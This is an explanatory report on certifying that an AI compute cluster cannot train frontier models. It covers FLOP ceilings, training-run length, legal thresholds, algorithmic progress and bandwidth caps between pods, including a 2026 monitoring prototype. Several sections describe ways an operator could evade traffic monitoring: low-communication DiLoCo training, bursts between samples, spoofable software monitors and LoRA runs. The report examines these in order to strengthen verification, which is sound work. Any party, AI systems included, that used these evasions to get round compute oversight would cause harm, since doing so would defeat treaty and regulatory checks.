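# Certifying that an AI compute cluster is physically unable to train frontier models

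## What such a certificate would claim, and who would want one

An AI compute cluster is a set of chips, often many thousands, wired together to work on a single job. The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI, and the best known are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The same cluster can train new AI models or run finished ones for customers, which makes it hard to restrict the training of the most capable new models, usually called frontier models, without switching off the ones people already use. One proposed solution is a certificate. The operator would present evidence that the cluster, as it stands, cannot train a frontier model, and an outside party would check it. So far the idea exists as designs and small prototypes.

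Researchers call the operator making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The verifier could be a regulator, a customer's government or a treaty partner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, uses these terms and proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic with the outside world. The calculations use an example cluster of 139 racks (tall cabinets of equipment), each with 72 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators, or 10,008 in total.

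### Training, inference and the traffic between chips

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions of each next word with the actual next word, and calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Together, these corrections are called the gradient. The software applies them and moves on to the next batch, and each such cycle is a step. Post-training adjusts the model after pretraining, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software changes the weights to make good answers more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers.

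Training needs far more chips at once than inference does. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training a large model can take tens of thousands of GPUs in parallel, while tens of GPUs are enough to serve the largest models. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives figures of 8,000 racks for training a model with a trillion weights and a handful for serving it.

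The amount of data the chips exchange matters more for a certificate. To finish pretraining in months, the operator runs many copies of the model in parallel and gives each copy different text. At every step each copy computes its own gradient, and the copies have to combine these gradients before they continue, or they would diverge into different models. A gradient has one number per weight, so each exchange is about as big as the model. Copies that do inference have nothing to combine, because a single copy handles each request.

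*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data each group of chips must exchange with the others to train or run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group must both send and receive the gradient, which is about 1.3 terabytes. With a step roughly every ten seconds, that requires more than 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, the paper assumes 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per GPU and two bytes per token, so a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 million bytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a gap of the same order on real hardware, about 1 gigabyte per second for training against 10 kilobytes per second for inference, but they tested only four older GPUs in two machines.

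Training and inference traffic differ in this way only between copies of a model. Inside the group of chips that holds a single copy, traffic is heavy in both cases, so a limit has to apply to traffic entering or leaving the group. The figures also cover only pretraining in which every weight changes. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference with a little training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a traffic limit would stop it.

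### Three claims in one sentence

An operator who says "this cluster cannot train a frontier model" could mean any of three things.

The strongest claim is an **inability claim**: the cluster cannot train above a stated scale, however long the operator tries. This is true of chips without power, but it is hard to sustain for chips that run, because a slow cluster can reach any total of FLOP given enough time. Even very small sites have this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 accelerator). Few people would bother to train that much on 16 H100s, but at 8-bit precision and 40% of their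 rated speed, the chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years, so an inability claim about them would be false.

A **slowdown claim** is more modest. The cluster could do the training, but only over a stated time or at a stated slowdown factor, which is how many times more chip-hours the run needs than it would without the limit. The clearest case is *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the vendor Lucid Computing that divides a cluster into pods (groups of accelerators with fast links inside and restricted links to everything outside) and routes requests among them at random. Lucid Computing says it aims to either prevent frontier training or make it need at least about 350 times as many chip-hours. Its reference run uses about 10^27 FLOP to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for a current frontier model. A factor of 350 would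 lengthen that run on the example cluster from around nine and a half months to some 277 years. Nobody has yet built or attacked the design, and the factor comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, so the factor is best read as a careful guess.

A **non-use claim** is a claim that the cluster can train a frontier model but does not. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* uses the wording "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". The verifier has to establish what the chips did from logs, recorded traffic or repeated computations, and this evidence covers only the period the verifier watched.

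Most proposals that people describe as physical actually support the slowdown claim. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say a verifier can accept either that some compute is incapable of a large run or that it is capable but busy with something else. They find pods with narrow external links especially promising, but they say these pods stop chips from taking part "efficiently" in a distributed run, and they group them with ways of classifying what chips are doing. Similarly, they hope that future inference-only chips would be highly inefficient at training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that an operator could make up for a traffic limit by training for longer, but they argue that a reasonable limit would slow training by a prohibitive amount, for example 100 times.

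This seems fine as a basis for policy, as long as everyone reads the certificate as a statement about cost and time. Whether 100 or 350 is enough then depends on the cluster's size and on what counts as a frontier model.

### Physical and administrative limits

A physical limit is a property of the hardware or the site that somebody must physically change before a large training run becomes practical. If the network links between racks are slow, for example, the operator has to bring in faster equipment, install it and reconnect thousands of accelerators. The time this takes is the reversal time, and a verifier who visits at shorter intervals has a chance of catching the work before it is finished.

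An administrative limit is a promise, contract term, licence condition or law that forbids a use the hardware would allow. One example is a cloud contract that allows the customer to run models but not train them. Such a limit can carry heavy penalties, but it has no reversal time, because the customer can start a forbidden run as soon as they decide to break the contract.

Software limits are hard to classify as either promises or physical limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored network traffic with software on the prover's own machines, which they call trivially spoofable because the prover controls both the measurement and the report. A cap that an administrator can lift from a keyboard counts as a promise, even if it caps a cable. If the same cap is in a sealed device that both parties have inspected, the operator has to tamper with the device to get around it, so it is reasonable to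 call the limit physical.

### Who would want one

Scher and Thiergart want to exempt as many sites as possible from monitoring, mainly to cut the verifier's costs and to spare people who are very unlikely to pose a risk. They suggest basing exemptions on the number and type of chips. But they acknowledge that if distributed training keeps improving, several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a run that none could manage alone, and that a government cheating on a treaty would have strong reason to do this. The example cluster has twice that many chips, so its operator could not expect an exemption based on size and would have to accept some limit on the cluster before being exempted.

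A second use is to keep existing models running while training stops. The draft by Scher and colleagues would halt new large-scale training but preserve access to current AI, and its monitoring first checks whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Without a way to tell, the fallback is to shut the chips down. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight treaty proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard complete shutdown as the only measure that stays reliable when all others leave doubt. They also expect governments to be more willing to sign if verification lets permitted work continue. That is plausible, though no one has been able to test it.

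Rivals may also want certificates to reassure each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists building confidence as a purpose of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations. For this purpose, a physical limit has an advantage over proof of what the chips did, because it can be checked while the operator's code stays private. Checking a log by repeating part of the work requires the verifier's side to have that code in some form, and Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures governments will guard it as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Verifiers can confirm narrow links between pods with physical access and cameras instead. An operator might therefore offer the limit voluntarily, before any treaty exists. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest this order, with companies adopting the limit first and regulators possibly requiring it later.

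In all these uses, the certificate covers only one declared cluster, so a rival with an undeclared site could still hold accurate certificates for all its declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden facilities is the first part of a treaty to fail as dangerous training comes to need less compute.

### What counts as a frontier model

Legislators and treaty drafters have mostly drawn the line in FLOP, and they have drawn it in different places.

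The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption gives the developer extra duties but prohibits nothing. It still stands after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the amendment did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. The threshold may still change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law.

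California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It too places duties on developers without banning the training itself. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the same figure as a threshold for reporting. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards, and capping post-training separately at 10^23 FLOP. The proposal has no signatories, and they expect negotiators to adjust the numbers. They set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The ban would have made DeepSeek-R1 illegal, since its training used about 4×10^24 FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the thresholds in earlier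 treaty proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

Whether a cluster passes can depend on which threshold is chosen. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation (the share of rated speed that a real run achieves), the unrestricted example cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in three days and 10^26 in a month. If a limit slowed every run by a factor of 100, the cluster would still reach the draft treaty's threshold within a month and the European one in under ten months, but it would take about eight years to reach California's.

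Defining "frontier" as a number of FLOP misses two things. First, the legal thresholds count all the compute that went into a model, wherever it was used, whereas a certificate can cover only what one cluster could add (rules about clusters themselves are a separate matter). An operator could bring in a model that someone else pretrained with 9×10^24 FLOP and push it over the European threshold with fairly little further training. Second, models can gain capability after training. Ansari argues that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try many times. His figures are illustrative, but the effect weakens an inference-only certificate, because the cluster keeps its full capacity to run models this way.

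### What the certificate has to name

The certificate first has to state how many FLOP the cluster could contribute and over what period, since the total grows for as long as the chips run. It also has to name the type of model and the kind of training. Lucid Computing's factor of 350 applies to models much larger than the ones a pod is meant to serve. The factor shrinks as the forbidden model gets smaller, and Lucid claims nothing about training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that fits inside one pod.

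The certificate should also state its assumptions about training methods. Lucid Computing's estimate drops from about 350 to about 140 if two techniques that nobody has yet shown to work at frontier scale both succeed, and a certificate that left this out would look more reliable than it is. For the same reason, the certificate needs an expiry date. Lucid Computing advises the parties to recalculate the limits at that point, using current pod hardware, model designs and declared storage.

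For the example cluster with a slowdown factor of 100, the text might run like this:

> Until 31 December 2027, the 139 racks at this site cannot contribute more than 2×10^25 FLOP in any twelve months to pretraining a language model too large for one rack, using any training method published before 1 October 2026. The certificate lapses if anyone alters the links between racks.

A verifier who cares about 10^26 FLOP could accept that, but one who works to the European threshold would have to ask for lower-bandwidth links or fewer racks.

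## What the chips, the power supply and time allow

The most direct support for a certificate is a multiplication. The compute that a cluster can put into a training run is at most

number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time.

An inspector can count the chips, and the manufacturer publishes their rated speed. Utilisation has to be estimated, and time is the hardest factor to bound.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates a rack of 72 GB200s at 1.62×10^17 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. The example cluster's 139 racks are therefore rated at 2.25×10^19 FLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation they deliver about 9×10^18. At that speed the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in 13 days, 10^26 in 128 days and 10^27 in three and a half years.

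The same chips calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but less precisely. If a whole run used 8-bit numbers, the times would fall to about 6 days, 64 days and 21 months. Developers usually keep some sensitive steps at higher precision, so the real speedup is a little less than twofold.

The rating that the parties write into the certificate matters a good deal. NVIDIA lists the rack at 720 PFLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, but its ratings normally assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half the weights are zero. Ordinary training does not meet that condition. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, a specification sheet, gives 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU without the shortcut, or 360 PFLOP/s per rack, about a tenth more than Rahman's figure implies. The 8-bit times quoted earlier for the example cluster (three days for 10^25 FLOP, a month for 10^26) are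 based on the 720 PFLOP/s rating and should be about 2.2 times as long. The shorter times would be right if developers learned to train frontier models in 4-bit arithmetic, where the rack reaches 720 PFLOP/s without sparsity, so a verifier who wants a worst case could reasonably keep them.

The 40% utilisation figure is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, has utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and the estimates rise slightly from year to year. At 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, the example cluster would need 51 days to perform 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

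### How long a run can last

An argument from economics puts a limit on time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train. Starting late means better chips, better algorithms and usually a bigger budget. If these improve together at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D yields compute in proportion to

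e^(gS) × (D − S),

and this is greatest when D − S = 1/g. In a longer run, each day of delay at the start would have gained more from progress than it lost in training time. Splitting g into growth in hardware, software and investment gives the longest worthwhile run:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

Rahman applies the formula to two situations. In the first, today's, computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 3 and spending on frontier training by 3.5. The logarithms of these factors add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. The second is a world under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. The sum falls to 0.49 and T rises to 740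 days. A treaty that slows progress therefore makes very long runs worthwhile, because runs started later take longer to overtake them.

The lower value depends heavily on the budget term. Epoch AI leaves that term out of its own update of the calculation, because developers can now add newly bought chips during a run, and gets 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). It also finds that frontier runs have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year and at that rate would reach this limit around 2027.

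For a certified cluster, neither version fits perfectly. The operator has already bought the chips and may not add more, so waiting brings only better software. With software alone in the formula, the longest worthwhile run is about 11 months at Rahman's present growth rate and two and a half years under the treaty. The most that the example cluster could contribute at 40% utilisation is then:

| Length of run | 16-bit | 8-bit |
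|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (present growth) | 1.1×10^26 FLOP | 2.1×10^26 FLOP |
| 11 months (present growth, software only) | 2.6×10^26 FLOP | 5.2×10^26 FLOP |
| 740 days (restrictive treaty) | 5.8×10^26 FLOP | 1.2×10^27 FLOP |

The cluster can reach 10^26 FLOP within four and a half months, so the operator cannot truthfully claim otherwise. The claim that it cannot reach 10^27 FLOP holds comfortably for runs of that length. Under the treaty, that claim holds only if the operator sticks to 16-bit arithmetic, and a verifier should treat it as false there because the operator can change the arithmetic in software.

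Small sites come closer to being physically unable to train a frontier model. Sixteen H100s running for 740 days would produce about 4×10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 8×10^23 in 8-bit. Both are below the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty bans training, though the 8-bit run would just pass that limit at 50% utilisation. The same chips would take nine days to pass 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval. These figures also assume that the site works alone. In Rahman's simulations, two such groups joined by an ordinary internet connection are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP.

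I think a certificate can rely on T to some extent, but only against an operator who is racing. Sevilla and colleagues limit their conclusion to developers who are getting the most compute per dollar. A government that wants a particular capability and doesn't mind getting it late could keep training for longer.

 

Rahman points out that the longer an operation runs, the more chances investigators have to find it. This helps against a secret site but matters less for a declared one. An operator can save a half-trained model when one certificate ends and resume training under the next, so the verifier has to add up compute across renewals.

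### What the electricity supply allows

A second ceiling comes from the power supply, and a verifier can calculate it without counting chips:

site power ÷ overhead × rated FLOP per joule × utilisation × time.

Overhead covers cooling and everything else that draws power without doing arithmetic. According to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, by the cloud provider DataCrunch, a GB200 GPU draws 1,200 watts, so the 72 GPUs in a rack draw about 86 kilowatts. If other processors, switches and losses bring the rack to 120 kilowatts, and cooling adds 20%, the example cluster needs 20 megawatts, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic uses about 62 gigawatt-hours. A real verifier would replace both assumed allowances with meter readings.

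Estimating FLOP from megawatts without knowing the chips can produce large errors. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent. The example cluster is equivalent to about 23,000 H100s and needs under 900 watts for each. A verifier who applied the New Carlisle ratio to the example cluster's 20-megawatt site would underestimate its computing capacity by more than two-fifths.

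Newer chips raise the ceiling that a power supply sets on training, because they do more arithmetic per joule. On DataCrunch's figures, an H100 does 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic and a GB200 about 2.1×10^12, so replacing H100s with GB200s raises the ceiling by almost half with the same power supply. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports a twelvefold gain in hardware efficiency over ten years and a further eightfold gain from lower precision. Together these come to about 1.6 times a year, which would double the training capacity of a fixed supply every 18 months if the operator kept replacing the chips. Lower precision can't keep adding gains for long, since few bits remain to remove, but it is still adding some. NVIDIA gives the successor rack, the GB300 NVL72, the same 8-bit and 16-bit ratings as the GB200 version but a 4-bit rating 50% higher, at 1,080 PFLOP/s without sparsity.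 Anyone setting a power limit therefore has to specify which chips it is based on.

A more basic weakness of limits on power and chip numbers is that they restrict inference as much as training. To stay below 10^26 FLOP over 740 days in 8-bit arithmetic, the example cluster would have to shrink from 139 racks to 12, with a power supply of about 1.7 megawatts. Staying below 10^25 FLOP would leave it with a single rack. Either cut would remove more than 90% of its capacity for serving existing models.

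### What frontier models take

Whether the cluster's ceiling is low enough also depends on how much compute frontier models use, and there is less and less public evidence on this. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The example cluster would need 21 months to match it in 16-bit arithmetic, or between ten and eleven months in 8-bit. It could match some other well-known models in under three months. By the estimates that Rahman uses, GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP (27 days on the cluster), Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8×10^25 (49 days) and GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25 (85 days).

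Many of these numbers are inferred. When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI may estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a range of 1.1 to 5. Epoch gives no figure for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because reasoning models score higher by computing more at inference, so their training compute can no longer be inferred from their scores. If a certificate puts a cluster a factor of two or three below "the frontier", that margin is within the error of the estimate.

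Only informal guesses seem to be available for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3×10^27 FLOP, "probably" for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would take the example cluster four and a half years in 16-bit arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and extending that trend from Grok 4 to October 2026 gives nearly 4×10^27 FLOP. No one has published a measurement to check this extrapolation against.

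### Why a fixed number of FLOP expires

If "frontier" means whatever the leading developers are doing, the certificate becomes more reliable over time, because their compute grows and the cluster's doesn't. But it becomes less reliable if "frontier" means a level of capability that the parties consider dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, with around a fifth of the training compute.

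Estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale, separates the effect of compute from that of better methods, and estimates about sixfold a year, with results from 1 to 50 across three model families. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. The median slope is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 60-fold, though the paper forecasts 20-fold for the following year. The Epoch AI essay reviews this literature and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

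To see what this means for a certificate, suppose a cap holds a cluster to 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used 50 times as much. Counting from its release in July 2025, and assuming a constant rate, the capped cluster could train an equally capable model by these dates:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap no longer prevents a Grok 4 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | early 2029 |
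| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | autumn 2027 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | early 2027 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20-fold | autumn 2026 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | mid-2026 |

The fastest estimates rest on few data points, and the Epoch AI essay mentions similar fits that give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. It also reports an objection that the threefold figure could be up to nine times too high. But the verifier is the one harmed if the estimate is too low, so tenfold seems a sensible planning figure. A one-year certificate would need a margin of at least tenfold when issued, or 50-fold to cover the top of Epoch AI's interval.

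Capped clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together the improvements saved less than a factor of ten. Most of the historical gain seems to come from two changes that save more as training runs get larger, chiefly the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, developers confined to small runs would see much slower progress, and a treaty that froze compute would also stop some algorithmic progress. This lends some support to Rahman's low growth rates under a treaty, but little reassurance about a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million weights and the results extend to about 10^23 FLOP only by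 extrapolation.

Better training data may also account for much of the progress. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation mostly helps a model catch up with its teacher, so it is a poor way to go beyond the frontier. But a certified cluster may still run existing frontier models, and the operator can use them to generate training data without using any of the FLOP that the certificate limits.

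## Capping the network between groups of chips

Removing chips or electricity reduces both inference and training. A cap on traffic between pods could limit training while largely sparing inference, because a pod that answers requests sends little data to other pods. The operator would keep the fast links inside each pod and restrict all traffic entering or leaving it.

### What crosses the network

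Data-parallel training is the usual way to spread pretraining over many pods. Each pod holds a complete copy of the model. At every step it sends out its gradient, receives the average of all the pods' gradients and uses that average to update its weights. Only this exchange needs a fast connection. The training text for one step is tiny compared with the gradient, at a few hundred kilobytes per pod in one large training run. In inference, a pod usually only receives prompts and sends back answers.

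Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1 at about 10^11 bytes per second in training and only 10^6 for a 72-GPU pod doing inference. Their inputs are rough, since the length of a step varies a lot and many setups produce fewer than the 10,000 tokens per second per GPU that they assume. But a threefold error in either input would hardly matter when the estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

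The inference figure leaves out the KV cache, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. This cache holds the intermediate results a model stores for the conversation so far, and it takes up far more space than the text. Some operators process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which requires sending the cache across the network. Under a cap, they would have to do both inside the same pod.

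### A pod of 128 chips and one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart proposed a specific cap in 2024. They adapted a RAND proposal to manufacture chips in a "fixed set" whose members communicate quickly only with each other, but their version also works for chips already in data centres. Their example pod has 128 H100s and may send and receive at most 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) each way. A fast link between chips in a data centre carries 400 gigabits per second, or 400,000 times as much.

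The pod size is based on the 128 H100s that Meta used for each copy of Llama 3.1-405B during most of its pretraining. A pod this large can also run inference efficiently.

Training by the ordinary method needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between pods as inference. In training, each pod has to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, and receive the same amount. For inference, Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would need 85 KB/s, allowing 17 bits per token (enough to number every token in Llama's vocabulary). Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s.

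Scher and Thiergart rely on only part of that gap, because an operator trying to get around the cap would use low-communication training. They assume the operator could exchange gradients a hundredth as often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Each pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 KB/s is about a hundredth of this, so the run would still take around 100 times as long, and the cap leaves enough room for the 85 KB/s of inference. The two savings come from separate experiments, one of them on fine-tuning, and Scher and Thiergart concede that multiplying them is imprecise.

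The calculation also assumes that the pods exchange gradients through a central server that has a fast connection and may be outside the data centre. The cap therefore has to cover a pod's internet traffic as well as its traffic to neighbouring pods.

An operator could instead divide the work by pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results for each token to the next pod. The pods no longer exchange whole gradients, and the gap between training and inference traffic narrows from a factor of 1.5 million to a factor of more than 1,000. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods hold a model that represents each token by 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each. Under the cap, they could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the data a hundredfold. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens per second on a similar number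 of chips, so pipeline parallelism looks much less attractive than low-communication training.

A limit this low would also make it slow for honest operators to load models, with the Llama model taking about 75 days to load into a pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest networking equipment with a physical switch that allows either 1 Mb/s or 400 Gb/s. The operator could then load a model at full speed periodically, for example every 48 hours, while cameras and occasional inspections confirm the position of the switch. They think engineers could have such equipment ready in under two years, since it needs few changes to existing technology.

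### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Each machine had two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A small program on each machine read the network counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds. Another program raised an alarm if traffic between the machines exceeded 1 MB/s or totaled more than 2 GB in an hour.

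They measured the following traffic:

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2, clips of about five seconds | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
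| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, almost nothing in between |

The figures for ordinary training are somewhat high for models of this size because Sarbakysh and Moskvin split a single copy of the model across both machines, so every step moved weights over the link as well as gradients. On a production cluster, each pod would normally hold a whole copy and exchange only gradients. This doesn't affect the comparison much, since the training traffic was at least 200,000 times that of text inference.

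The DiLoCo run was an attempt to evade the monitoring. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains alone for many steps, 500 in this case, and then shares its accumulated changes with the other groups. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to around 100 GB, and training still progressed. The monitoring flagged the run anyway, because each exchange pushed traffic far above 1 MB/s for long enough to set off the alarm.

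A verifier can learn more from this result about alarms than about caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time, but they give no timings for training under such a limit. Their totals allow a rough estimate. The ordinary run would have moved its 10 TB in about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s, but would have needed 116 days at 1 MB/s, 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run would have needed 28 hours to move its 100 GB at 1 MB/s. If that run originally lasted about as long as the ordinary one, the cap would have slowed it only about twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard as prohibitive. The alarm would still have caught the run if its exchanges had been spread out evenly, since its average traffic would have been around 20 MB/s.

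### What the prototype leaves open

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They used only four GPUs, far fewer than a production cluster, and the links inside each machine were about 20 times slower than usual. They expect similar results on better hardware and rank that test first in their future work.

This seems likely for text, because the traffic follows from the size of the model and the number of tokens, but it is less clear for images. At most four A100s, serving one image request every two seconds, produced traffic peaks of 700 KB/s. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, a rack of 72 would peak at about 12.6 MB/s, before accounting for the higher speed of newer chips. That is close to the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculate for low-communication training, so it would be hard to tell image serving from training by traffic volume. Stronger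 image compression would help. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping most pods for text and watching the others more closely, or letting models accept images but produce only text.

A bigger problem is that the operator controls the monitoring software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they designed the prototype to build confidence within one country and that wider use needs a more secure version. One option is hardware attestation, in which a security chip cryptographically verifies the software on a machine. The attestation would have to establish that nobody changed the readings and that the monitor covers every link. Their prototype covered the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each machine but not, for example, separate management networks.

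The 15-second sampling leaves another gap, because an operator could send data in short bursts between samples. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that the bursts would still count towards the hourly total and set off the 2 GB alarm. That alarm is stricter than the 1 MB/s alarm, since 2 GB over an hour averages only 556 KB/s. They add that sampling doesn't matter if equipment enforces the cap instead of just reporting breaches. Millisecond-scale monitoring would catch shorter bursts, but they found it hard to build and expect it to make the mechanism much more expensive to adopt.

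Loading a model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit in their tests too. They suggest judging traffic over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is permitted before passing it on. They also note that loading moves data in one direction, whereas training needs both. For the example cluster, this suggests letting the operator bring weights into a rack at full speed but never lift the cap on outgoing traffic. At 1 MB/s, a rack would need more than 15 days to send out one uncompressed gradient for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

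Another gap is that a LoRA run could fit under a cap that stops full pretraining. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged, and the gradient shrinks with the number of weights being trained. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how much capability an operator could gain this way.

### Alarms, throttles, devices and missing cables

A certificate that mentions a "bandwidth limit" needs to specify what enforces it. An alarm doesn't restrict traffic, so it helps only if someone can trust its readings and responds in time. It is better suited to supporting a claim that the cluster was not used to train frontier models than a claim that it is unable to train them.

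A **software throttle** on the operator's machines delays traffic above the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an engineering team could set up simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying hardware. But an administrator can remove the throttle just as easily, so the cap holds only if the operator keeps its promise.

A **separate limiting device** enforces the cap outside the operator's ordinary software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the hardware firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit bandwidth at each tray, the unit of a rack that holds a few accelerators. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, DPUs are programmable processors with their own memory, placed between a server's network card and its main processor. The limit can therefore run on a processor that the server's administrator does not control,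 provided the verifier can trust the DPU's software and the device is sealed against tampering.

Amodo's limiter is hard to evaluate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a success but describe it in only a couple of sentences and give no measurements. According to the description of *Fides*, an open-source testbed for verification software, Amodo marked its work on "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started in a status report. If that is accurate, the limiter is probably at an early stage.

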